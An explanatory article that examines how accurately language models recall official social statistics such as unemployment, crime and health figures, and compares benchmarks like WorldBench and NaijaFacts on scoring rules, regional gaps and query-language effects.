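# How reliably language models recall social statistics and express uncertainty about them

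## Official statistics, language models and what counts as a correct figure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these programs for social statistics, such as the population of Nigeria, the share of Americans out of work, the rate of violent crime or the prevalence of diabetes. Most of these questions can be answered with an official statistic, a figure that a national statistical office, government agency or international body publishes under a stated definition. Researchers can therefore check the programs' answers, and they have built tests that put hundreds or thousands of these questions to a model and compare its replies with the published figures.

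The research measures the accuracy and calibration of models' replies. Accuracy is how close the figures come to the published ones. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Measuring either one requires a reference value, the published figure against which a researcher scores the answer. This value has to be chosen carefully because there may be more than one official figure. The United States, for example, has several official rates of violent crime for the same year, and a model's answer can match one of them but be scored as badly wrong against another.

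### How an agency makes a figure

The US unemployment rate is a convenient example because the agency that produces it describes its procedure in detail. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Statisticians call this kind of quantity an indicator, meaning that it has a fixed definition and an agency measures it repeatedly.

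The official definition of unemployment is narrower than the everyday one. In *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count even if they haven't searched. Answering a job advertisement counts as looking for work, but just reading one does not. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed, so people who stop searching drop out of both numbers. This matters for the November 2026 figure because the rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point in a month when, as Rainey notes, the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

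The rate covers civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Its reference period is a single week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. Anyone who did any paid work in that week counts as employed.

Official figures also differ in their source. Agencies draw on censuses, which try to count everybody, surveys, which question a sample, and administrative records, which offices keep for their own purposes. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey, though some people assume it comes from an administrative record, the list of people drawing unemployment benefit. That list would miss most of the unemployed, because the self-employed are not covered, new entrants to the labour market have not yet earned benefits, and others exhaust their benefits or never apply. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description, last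 updated in 2015, only about a third of the unemployed had received regular benefits, on average, over the previous decade. A monthly census would cost too much and take too long, so the Census Bureau interviews a sample of about 60,000 eligible households each month and weights the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state.

Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample's result and what a full count would give. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the chance at 90% that its monthly estimate of the number of unemployed people is within about 300,000 of the full count. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* puts the smallest change in the unemployment rate that the bureau would treat as more than chance at 0.21 of a percentage point in September 2025 and 0.26 over the two months to November 2025, when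 the response rate fell to a record low of 64.0%. The drop from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026 is smaller than both thresholds, so it could be due to chance. A model that answers 4.1% for that month has the published figure wrong, even though the survey is hardly precise enough to distinguish the two values.

Agencies also change figures after publishing them. Each edition of a figure is called a vintage, and newspapers often print the first one. The monthly count of jobs, which comes from a separate survey of employers, can change considerably between vintages. The report for November 2026 took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Agencies sometimes leave the old vintage in circulation deliberately. In early 2026 the bureau announced that it would revise every household-survey estimate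 for January in its database to take in new population figures, but would leave the original news release unchanged.

Some figures do not exist, such as the US unemployment rate for October 2025. The 2025 shutdown stopped the household survey for the whole October collection period, and the bureau did not collect the data later. Its tables show a dash for that month, and its 2025 average is based on the other eleven.

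### One name, several figures

Unemployment at least has a single official definition. Two official programmes measure crime, but they measure different things under similar names, and their figures can differ by a factor of six or more.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compiles offences that police forces record. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts violent crime at 327.6 offences per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, down from 362.9 in 2024. Violent crime here means murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The figure is partly an estimate, because the FBI fills in data for agencies whose returns are missing or incomplete. The 17,075 agencies that sent in data cover 96.2% of the enrolled population.

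The other programme, the National Crime Victimization Survey, asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not anyone told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives a rate of 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 persons aged 12 or older. That rate includes simple assault, the less serious kind, which makes up more than half of the total and which the FBI's violent crime rate leaves out. It excludes murder because the survey relies on interviews with victims. About 48% of the victimisations in the survey were reported to the police.

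Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, bring the two programmes closer together by taking simple assault out of the survey rate. The match is still loose. The survey omits children under 12, homeless people, people in institutions and crimes against businesses, all of which can appear in police records. A further complication arrived in 2024, when the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sponsors the survey, gave half of the sample a redesigned questionnaire. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report the results from that half. The same bureau also publishes police-based estimates of its own, which for 2024 came to 370.8 per 100,000 according to News From The States. The question "What was the US violent crime rate in 2024?" therefore has at least these answers:

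| Official measure for 2024 | Rate per 1,000 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded, FBI estimate | 3.6 | FBI |
| Police-recorded, Bureau of Justice Statistics estimate | 3.7 | News From The States |
| Survey, old questionnaire, without simple assault, reported to police | 5.3 | Remrey and Tinney |
| Survey, old questionnaire, without simple assault | 8.9 | Remrey and Tinney |
| Survey, new questionnaire, without simple assault | 9.9 | Truman and Tapp |
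| Survey, old questionnaire, all violent crime | 23.3 | Tapp and Coen |
| Survey, new questionnaire, all violent crime | 28.7 | Truman and Tapp |

The police rates are per 1,000 residents, and the survey rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, the crime analyst Asher (2026) points out that the new questionnaire picks up far more crime than the old one, and that the gap is generally wider for crimes that victims tend not to report.

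The two programmes can also disagree about the trend. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, found that for most years between 2000 and 2019 the FBI's rate of rape, robbery and aggravated assault stayed near the survey's rate of serious violence reported to police. But between 2021 and 2022, in Remrey and Tinney's figures, the survey rate without simple assault rose 75%, from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000, while the police-based rate rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. A model could therefore fairly answer that violent crime rose by three quarters in 2022 or that it barely rose. Unreported crime cannot explain the whole gap, since the survey's own rate of crimes reported to police also jumped, from 2.9 to 4.7. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the survey asks about the previous six months and counts crimes under the year of the interview, so its 2024 edition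 covers July 2023 to November 2024. Part may be due to sampling error, which is much larger for the survey, and the 95% range around its 2022 rate runs from 8.7 to 10.9.

In 2025 both measures fell, again by different amounts. The FBI's rate dropped 9.7% and the survey rate without simple assault dropped 25%. The survey's all-violence rate fell from 28.7 in 2024 to 25.7 in 2025 on the new questionnaire, a change that was not statistically significant. Comparing 25.7 with the 23.3 that the bureau published for 2024 would wrongly suggest that violence rose by a tenth, even though both figures are official and correct. A change of definition can also make figures in the FBI series misleading to compare. The recorded rape rate rose from 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013, the year the FBI began to collect data under a broader definition.

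Economic figures raise a similar problem because they can be nominal or real. Nominal gross domestic product (GDP) values a country's output at the prices of the day, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Adjusting pay for prices in the same way can turn a rise into a fall. Rainey reports that nominal US hourly wages grew 3% over the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%, so real wages fell by about 0.7%.

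### How a language model produces a number

An agency's database stores the figure 4.0 in a cell labelled with the indicator and the month. A language model has no such cell, only weights, which are a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted so that the model predicts text well. Recall means producing a figure, such as an unemployment rate, from these weights without outside help.

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the question and the text it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the computation again. A figure such as 4.1 may take three rounds, one each for the 4, the decimal point and the 1. Suppose that after "4." a model gives the digit 1 a probability of 50%, the digit 2 30% and the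 digit 3 20% (the numbers are invented). If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, two people who ask the same question will see the same figure 38% of the time.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software draws each token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so the model in the example would answer 4.1 every time. That consistency would not be evidence of accuracy, because half of the probability would still be on other digits. Rewording the question can also shift the probabilities. Researchers do not always control the temperature. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on official figures for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The researchers left the six commercially hosted models at their providers' default temperatures because one of them, Claude Opus 5, rejects an explicit temperature. They ran two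 small models on their own hardware at 0.1.

Training partly explains why language models make errors with numbers. It raises the probability of the token that came next in the text, and in its usual form it gives no credit for a near miss. If the text reads 4.1, a prediction of 4.2 counts as just as wrong as one of 4.9. The training text is also inconsistent. It contains first and revised versions of the same figure, crime rates from both police records and surveys, and articles that give the previous year's figure. Nothing in the training procedure identifies one of these as the official value.

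Training text also has a cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 cannot have read the November unemployment rate, which came out on 4 December. It may still answer 4.0%, because the rate moves slowly and a figure near the last one in its training text is a good guess. A scorer would mark that answer correct, although the model did not recall it.

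Retrieval differs from recall because software fetches documents or data when the question is asked and places them in the model's input, so the figure no longer has to come from the model's weights. The model still generates its answer token by token and can take the wrong row or year from a table, but a reader can open the document and check. A test of recall has to run with search switched off, and a published accuracy score means little unless the researchers say whether they tested recall or retrieval.

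### Scoring an answer

If a model answers 5% when the reference value for unemployment is 4%, the scoring rule determines whether the answer counts as wrong, slightly wrong or right. The table applies five common rules to that answer and to three other replies.

| Rule | "5%" | "3%" | "4.1%" | Model declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong, or left out |
| Match within 10% of the reference value | wrong | wrong | right | wrong, or left out |
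| Second model as judge, rounding allowed | wrong | wrong | up to the judge | wrong, or left out |
| Absolute error | 1 point | 1 point | 0.1 point | no score |
| Absolute relative error | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | no score |

Exact match is the simplest rule and suits figures that have one printed form. If the correct figure is 4%, it marks 4.1% and 40% wrong without distinguishing between them, and a program that compares characters instead of values will also reject "4.0%".

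Allowing a tolerance solves this problem, but the threshold is arbitrary. A tolerance of 10% of the reference value accepts anything from 3.6% to 4.4%, and a tolerance of one percentage point also accepts 5%. The 4.1% in the table is the rate for October 2026, so a 10% tolerance gives full marks to the previous month's figure. If an indicator changes slowly, a wide tolerance can make a model that is years out of date look current.

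Using a second model as judge helps with free text, where the same quantity can appear as "4 per cent", "four in a hundred" or "4.0%". In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, the judge, Claude Opus 5, accepted differences in format, punctuation and rounding and rejected figures that differed materially. It reached a verdict on all but 9 of 16,000 answers. The judge also decided which differences were material, and readers cannot tell from the final percentage how it did so. The team used no human graders or second judge, and left both for later work.

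Mean absolute error drops the verdict of right or wrong and averages the distances:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |answer − reference value|

where n is the number of questions. For the single answer of 5% it is one percentage point. The average makes sense only if all the questions share a unit. Put that miss together with a population figure that is wrong by a million and the mean error is 500,000.5 of nothing in particular. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, deal with this by dividing a model's mean absolute error by the error of a simple rival, an estimate from five records drawn at random from the group in question. A ratio below one means that the model did better than five records would.

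Absolute relative error removes the unit in another way. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, a test on World Bank data for about 200 countries, chose it because their indicators run from percentages under ten to populations over a billion. For an answer a and a reference value b, neither of them negative, it is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

which for 5 and 4 gives 1/5, or 0.2. The more familiar version divides by the reference value and would give 0.25. Dividing by the larger number keeps every score between 0 and 1, so that one absurd answer cannot swamp an average, and it treats half and double alike: both score 0.5. The cost is compression at the top. An answer ten times too large scores 0.9 and one a hundred times too large scores 0.99, although the second would mislead a reader far more. Small rates suffer the opposite distortion. If the true unemployment rate were 0.1% and the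 model answered 0.2%, the score would be 0.5, the same as for doubling a country's population.

Averages also depend on how researchers treat abstention, when a model declines to give a figure or says that it is not known. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 60 right and declines the other 20. A second model gets the same 60 right, guesses at the 20 that the first declined and gets 4 of those right. If refusals count as wrong, the second model scores higher, by 64% to 60%. If refusals are excluded, the first scores higher, by 75% to 64%. Afolabi and colleagues mark refusals wrong. Moayeri and colleagues exclude them, along with replies that their software could not read, and obtained a number for 88.9% of about 44,500 questions. Both choices are reasonable, but the two tests' scores measure different things, and a model that declines mostly on hard questions will score higher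 under the second rule than it would if it had to answer them.

The software that extracts numbers from the replies also makes errors. When Moayeri and colleagues checked 945 extracted numbers by hand, 98.7% were correct. Among 825 answers with a relative error above 0.85, the extraction was correct for 93.7%, so roughly one in sixteen of these large errors came from the extraction rather than the model. The team reports the same trends when using medians, which extreme values hardly affect.

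### Building a test from official data

The usual method builds questions from a table of statistics. Moayeri and colleagues took 11 World Bank indicators, including population, unemployment and maternal mortality, and inserted each country's name into a fixed question about each indicator, which produced 2,225 questions per model. The prompt asked for only the number and gave one worked example, always about Switzerland. Because the reference values come directly from a database, researchers don't have to enter them by hand and can update the test whenever the World Bank publishes another year of data.

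A good question names one source and one year. As the seven crime rates above show, without a source the scorer is marking the model on whether it picked the same definition as the test's author. Afolabi and colleagues record the issuing body, the release and the reference year behind every answer. When they extended their method to all 54 African countries, they tied each indicator to a single survey programme or database, because figures differ between sources.

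Moayeri and colleagues handled dates differently. Their standard question names no year, and the reference value is the average of the past three years, which let them keep countries with gaps in the data. But nobody publishes such an average, and for an indicator that changes quickly, the method would penalise the best-informed answer. The FBI's murder rates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 6.0, 5.1 and 4.1 per 100,000, with a mean of 5.07, so a model that gave the exact figure for 2025 would have a relative error of 0.19. Most World Bank indicators change more slowly, and the team found that other ways of choosing the reference value changed it only a little.

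The number of questions can also overstate how much a test measures. In the Nigerian part of *NaijaFacts*, 81 of the 100 items come from one survey report. A model's score could depend largely on whether, and how often, its training text included that report, so the 100 items provide much less information than 100 unrelated facts would.

All these tests are limited as studies of estimation, because a published figure may appear word for word in the training text, in which case a correct answer shows only memory. Renda and colleagues avoid this with derived statistics, which are computed from survey records for a chosen subgroup and so are unlikely to be published anywhere. They take a public dataset such as the US national health examination survey, pick up to three conditions at random, and compute a mean from the records that satisfy them. For example, one statistic is the mean weight of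 adults with diabetes who are over 40, have raised cholesterol and take medication for depression. They discard a subgroup if it has too few records, or if its mean is too close to that of the whole dataset, since a model could then score well by giving the overall figure. The benchmark has 178 statistics from health, finance and labour data. Nineteen of them describe a whole dataset and may well have been published.

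The derived figure describes the records in the dataset. As the paper describes the procedure, the program takes an unweighted mean of the matching rows, but the health survey deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others and supplies weights to correct for this. An answer that was exactly right for American adults could therefore differ from the reference value. Subgroups are also small, which adds sampling error to the reference value. These are reasonable drawbacks to accept in order to prevent models from answering from memory, but they make the reference values less reliable than a national unemployment rate.

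### Numeric hallucination and other wrong figures

A numeric hallucination is a specific figure stated as fact that no source supports. Many wrong answers fall outside this definition. For example, the reference value for the FBI's 2025 violent crime rate is 327.6 per 100,000. An answer of 362.9 is outdated, because it is the rate for 2024. An answer of 2,570 uses another definition, because it is the survey's rate of 25.7 per 1,000 converted to a rate per 100,000. An answer of "about 330" differs only by rounding. An answer of 290.4 is a hallucination if nobody has ever published that figure as the national rate.

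The size of an error does not show which of these cases it belongs to. The absolute relative error is 0.10 for the outdated figure, 0.11 for the invented one, and 0.87 for the survey figure, which a federal agency did publish. An average error therefore cannot show how much a model makes up. The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. The outdated figure needs a newer source, the mismatched definition needs a more precise question, and the invented figure needs a model that declines to answer.

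Proving that no source supports a figure is hard, since the figure might be in some state report or an old newspaper. Researchers can avoid that search by using narrower tests. For example, Moayeri and colleagues take cases where a model cites the World Bank for a figure and check the World Bank's data. If the figure is not there, the citation is false, even if another source has the figure.

Missing figures can also be used to test whether a model abstains when it should. The bureau never produced a US unemployment rate for October 2025, so any number a model presents as the official rate for that month is made up. Test builders tend to remove such questions. For their 54-country set, for example, Afolabi and colleagues drop every item whose value is missing or ambiguous in the source. This is sensible for scoring accuracy, but it removes the questions on which abstention is the only correct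 answer.

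## Accuracy across countries, subjects and query languages

Language models recall official statistics less accurately for poor countries than for rich ones. Moayeri and colleagues showed this in 2024 by testing 20 models on World Bank data with their benchmark, *WorldBench*. The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, so their scores are out of date, but tests of much stronger models in 2026 found the same pattern.

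### The regional gap in *WorldBench*

The mean absolute relative error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 0.32 means that the larger of the model's figure and the reference figure is roughly one and a half times the smaller, and an error of 0.46 means that it is nearly double. Error also rose as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. High-income countries had the lowest error in 95% of the models, and low-income countries had the highest in 90%.

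Moayeri and colleagues then varied the test to see whether its design had caused the gap. The first four rows of the table leave out GPT-4, and the last two cover only the models the team ran on its own machines.

| Version of the test | North America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No year named, mean error | 0.325 | 0.475 | 1.5 |
| Question asks for 2021, mean error | 0.336 | 0.440 | 1.3 |
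| Question asks for 2016, mean error | 0.302 | 0.475 | 1.6 |
| No year named, median error | 0.190 | 0.462 | 2.4 |
| Worked example about Switzerland, mean error | 0.346 | 0.515 | 1.5 |
| Worked example about Mali, mean error | 0.379 | 0.466 | 1.2 |

The gap was as wide for 2016 as for recent years, so it cannot come only from African figures being too new for the models. The worked example in the prompt had a larger influence. When the team changed its country from Switzerland to Mali, the difference between the two regions fell by about half, from 0.169 to 0.087. This suggests that much of the gap in these small models depended on the prompt, although the paper describes the reduction as slight. One possible reason is that a model that cannot recall a figure gives a value close to the example, and a Swiss value is a better guess for Canada than for Chad.

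The size of a country does not explain its error either. Error correlated only weakly with population (−0.14) and total GDP (−0.19), and more strongly with output per worker (−0.40), which measures wealth rather than size. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found a similar pattern on another subject. When models estimated national survey results, their errors were smaller for countries with higher internet use and higher GDP per head. Depending on the model, internet use accounted for only 8% to 24% of the variation in error, and GDP per head for only 11% to 27%.

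In *WorldBench*, models sometimes cited a source for their number. The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank had a mean error of 0.465 against the World Bank's own data, no better than answers without a citation. One answer was off by a factor of almost exactly ten. Another was far from the figure for the year it cited but within 4% of the figure for the following year. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the citations are hallucinated. The mean error doesn't show how many of the 650 citations were false, since some answers may have been accurate and others wildly wrong, but it does show that a reader should not trust a figure more because the model attributes it to the World Bank.

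### Separating the country from the language

*WorldBench* asked every question in English, but many people who want to know about Nigeria will ask in Hausa or Yoruba. A wrong answer in those languages may mean that the model lacks the fact in every language, which Afolabi and colleagues call the knowledge effect. It may also mean that the model can give the fact in English but handles the other language badly, which they call the language effect. Their benchmark *NaijaFacts* measures the two effects separately.

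Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health. They wrote each one in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated it into English. The team asked each question in all five languages about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which makes 1,500 items per model. They tested six large general models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3) and two small models adapted to African languages (N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1).

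Comparing languages for the same country measures the language effect, and comparing countries in the same language measures the knowledge effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
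| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

When asked in English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries, a gap that weak command of the language cannot explain. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe the effect of knowledge as more than three times as large as the largest effect of language.

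That comparison makes the language effect look too small. Switching to Yoruba lowered the score on British questions by 22 points, but the Nigerian score started at 20% and could not fall that far. Proportions are a fairer measure. The switch removed 44% of the correct answers for each country, and the Nigerian score was close to 40% of the British one in all five languages. The two effects therefore roughly multiply. Asking about Nigeria instead of Britain removes about 60% of the correct answers, and asking in Yoruba instead of English removes a bit under half. The knowledge effect is still larger, but not three times as large.

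The averages also combine models that behave very differently. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions in English, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. The highest Nigerian score in any language was 31%, from GPT-5.6 in Igbo, but with 100 questions its three-point lead over the model's English score could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered British and American questions almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with changes between −6 and +3 points. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points on the same questions when asked in the Nigerian languages, about two thirds of their correct answers. For the best models, the query language makes little difference on facts they can recall, but the gap between countries is at least 37 points.

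A further experiment tested whether models fail because they cannot express an answer in the local language. The team kept the Nigerian questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin but asked for the answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo, so difficulty writing the answer does not explain the failures. Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know the fact. The experiment cannot support this, because the model still has to understand a question in Yoruba. Average accuracy on the same facts is 20.1% in English and 11.2% in Yoruba, so models must be failing in Yoruba on some facts that they can recall in English. Better evidence for missing knowledge is that about 80% of the answers are wrong when both question and answer are in English. Even then,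 a model may have encoded a fact that it fails to produce, as a later section discusses.

Much Yoruba text is about Nigeria, so asking in Yoruba might help a model answer questions about Nigeria. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes a test for this kind of benefit. It takes the difference between a model's ability in the local language and in English on questions about the region, then subtracts the same difference on questions that need no local knowledge. The remainder measures access to local knowledge, separate from general skill in the language. In the *NaijaFacts* table, switching from English to Yoruba lowers scores by 9 points on Nigeria and 22 on Britain. A similar subtraction would seem to favour Yoruba, but the proportional losses are equal, so the apparent advantage comes from the different starting scores. *The Masked Advantage* reduces this problem by estimating ability and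 question difficulty on a common scale instead of using raw percentages.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which tested models' factual knowledge of several nations, also found that asking about a nation in its own language did not produce the most accurate answers. Models did best in English, followed by German, Spanish and Russian. Some models were more accurate about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain, so models are not always more accurate about Western countries.

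Training on Nigerian languages did not make up for the missing facts. On the Nigerian questions in English, N-ATLaS scored 15% and AfroLlama-V1 scored 11%. N-ATLaS got only 6% right in Igbo, although it had about 200,000 Igbo training examples, as many as for Hausa or Yoruba. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The original Llama 3 is not among the eight models tested, so the results don't show how much the fine-tuning helped or hurt.

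### Objections to the Nigerian result

Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 are based on the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), the final survey report, which came out in October 2025. A shorter report of key indicators, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024), had appeared a year earlier. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 could have learned the headline results but not figures that appear only in the final report. Its errors on those figures would be due to its training cutoff, so they can't be used to judge how well it covers Nigeria.

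Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because models scored about the same on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2%) as on those from the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions draw on that census, so across eight models and five languages, 9.2% is 11 correct answers out of 120. One of the benchmark's census questions asks how many population classifications the 2006 census used (eight). Few people would know that however old the census was, so wrong answers to it are little evidence about whether the age of the data matters.

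Two other results are stronger evidence against the cutoff explanation. As the table above shows, the African gap in *WorldBench* was just as wide for 2016 figures, which were several years old when the models came out. Models also scored low on the extension of *NaijaFacts* to 54 countries, which draws on databases instead of one new report. The training cutoff may still account for part of the 30-point gap. Comparing scores on the 2024 survey questions with scores on matching questions from Nigeria's 2018 survey would show how much.

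The reference values for the three countries also have different origins. The Nigerian question writers took the Nigerian answers from official reports. For Britain and America, an AI research assistant found the figures, and the same writers checked and corrected them. If mistakes survived the check, they would lower the British and American scores, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one. The bias could also run the other way, because figures that a search tool finds easily are likely to be common in training text. The questions are not always identical either. Where changing only the country would have sounded unnatural, the team substituted a local equivalent, and five of the British answers come from legislation rather than a statistical release. The gap is too large for those five questions to explain.

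Claude Opus 5 was one of the models tested and also graded the answers. It may have graded its own answers leniently, although comparing answers with a given reference value leaves less room for favouritism than judging their quality would. It scored 28% on Nigeria in English, the same as GPT-5.6 and one percentage point below Grok 4.6. Leniency towards itself would also raise its scores for all three countries, so it could hardly explain the gap between them. A more serious risk is that it misread answers in Yoruba or Igbo and marked correct ones wrong, which would exaggerate the language effect. The answer-in-English experiment is a partial check on this. If misreading were common, scores should have risen when the answers were in English, but they barely changed.

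### Statistics compared with other subjects

The 54-country extension has 118 to 125 questions for each African country, all in English, and tests only one model, Claude Opus 5. The model correctly answered 95.8% of the 689 questions on culture, 97.7% of the 642 on politics, and 26.0% of the 5,358 on statistics.

Scores by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These scores combine questions on statistics with about 25 questions per country on culture and politics, nearly all of which the model answered correctly. Without those 25 questions, the scores are roughly 11% for Chad and 49% for Morocco, so accuracy on statistics varies more within Africa than the published scores do.

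Accuracy was 26%, but some of the other 74% of answers may have been close to the correct figure. The best model in *WorldBench* had a mean error of 3.6% on population, and a judge that allows only for rounding might reject many answers of that quality. The extension covers only African countries, so how Claude Opus 5 would do on the same indicators for Peru or Poland is unknown. Afolabi and colleagues argue that accuracy is higher for Britain and America than for any African country on comparable facts, but the British and American scores come from the original 100 questions, which differ from those in the extension.

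The difference in accuracy between subjects also depends on how common the chosen facts are. The culture and politics questions are about things like capitals, leaders and landmarks, which appear in far more documents than a typical survey percentage does. A fairer comparison would match each statistic with an equally obscure political fact.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) found a similar contrast within the United States. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,782 questions about 526 counties. About 8,700 are narrative questions generated from local news and local Reddit forums. The rest are numerical questions based on official and similar data on 34 indicators for 180 counties. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best scores on both types, with 52.5% on the narrative questions and 12.8% on the numerical ones. With web search, the best scores were 56.8% and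 15.5%. GPT-4o declined to answer most of the numerical questions.

Afolabi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models have a general difficulty with numbers. Three features of *LocalBench* weaken that reading:

- The scoring differs. For narrative answers, a second model judged whether the core meaning was correct and could consider partial credit. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the reference value. If a county's true average commute is 25 minutes, an answer of 26 is wrong.
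- The team filtered the narrative questions for quality and removed ones that it considered impossibly difficult. The questions from official data skipped this filter.
- Many of the indicators are obscure. Ten of the 34 count businesses without employees, for example in mining per 1,000 residents. Others include the share of cropland that farmers fertilised and the percentage of religious adherents who belong to the Southern Baptist Convention.

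*LocalBench* shows that models can recall official figures badly even for a rich and heavily documented country. It cannot show how much of the gap comes from the answers being numbers, because the numerical questions were also more obscure and had stricter marking.

Results on health point the same way. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots 21 questions about how common four diseases are in the United States. They put each question twice, in late 2023, and allowed a 10% difference from the reference value. ChatGPT-4 was right in 76.2% of its answers, Google Bard in 50.0% and ChatGPT-3.5 in 45.2%. All three did better on two common diseases, hypertension and diabetes, than on two rare ones, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and laryngeal cancer:

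| Chatbot, late 2023 | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Google Bard | 63.6% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 72.7% | 15.0% |

With so few questions, only the difference for ChatGPT-3.5 was statistically significant. The study also found that 9 of Bard's 65 different references did not exist and 7 had errors such as a wrong year or wrong page numbers. All 20 of ChatGPT-4's references were real, but only about half of its citations contained the information needed for a correct answer. These chatbots are long out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

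For crime outside Africa, the closest evidence from 2026 measures safety ratings, not recalled crime rates. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models, from the small Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Most models rated all the neighbourhoods of a city almost the same when the prompt gave only map coordinates, but when it gave the neighbourhood's name, the ratings varied and followed recorded violent crime moderately well in every model.

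The name also lowered the rating more in neighbourhoods with a larger Black population in Chicago and a larger Hispanic population in Los Angeles. In Chicago, the Black share of the population and the crime rate are so closely correlated (0.75) that the data cannot separate their effects. In Los Angeles, the effect remained in all seven models after Nguyen and Lin accounted for crime and income. An estimate can therefore track the official figures and still be biased against particular places. The study does not show whether the same bias would appear in these models' estimates of crime rates per 1,000 residents.

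### Tables, prose and repetition

A model may recall a country's politics but not its fertility rate. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that this is because official figures appear in the tables of PDF reports, whereas training text is mostly running prose. Public figures can therefore be almost absent from what the model learns.

Some independent evidence supports this. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and convert each page to plain text with software called an extractor. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Common Crawl contains a large number of tables, but the people who prepare training data have given them little emphasis, and the choice of extractor affects what happens to them. However, the paper tested how well models answer questions about a table they were given, not whether they remember its contents, and it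 covered web pages rather than PDF reports.

Eleven of the Nigerian questions in *NaijaFacts* ask about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR means (total fertility rate). Models' answers to these were correct 59.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the survey questions. Such facts appear in ordinary sentences, which may explain the difference. But these are also the only Nigerian questions whose answers are not numbers, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

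The explanation accounts less well for the gap between countries, because British and American statistics are in tables too. Of the American answers, 26 come from one National Center for Health Statistics report, yet the strongest models got most of the American questions right. The World Bank publishes its indicators in the same format for every country, but models were still less accurate on Africa. The table format alone therefore cannot account for the gap. The most likely other cause is a difference in how often writers copy each country's figures from tables into news stories, encyclopedias and textbooks.

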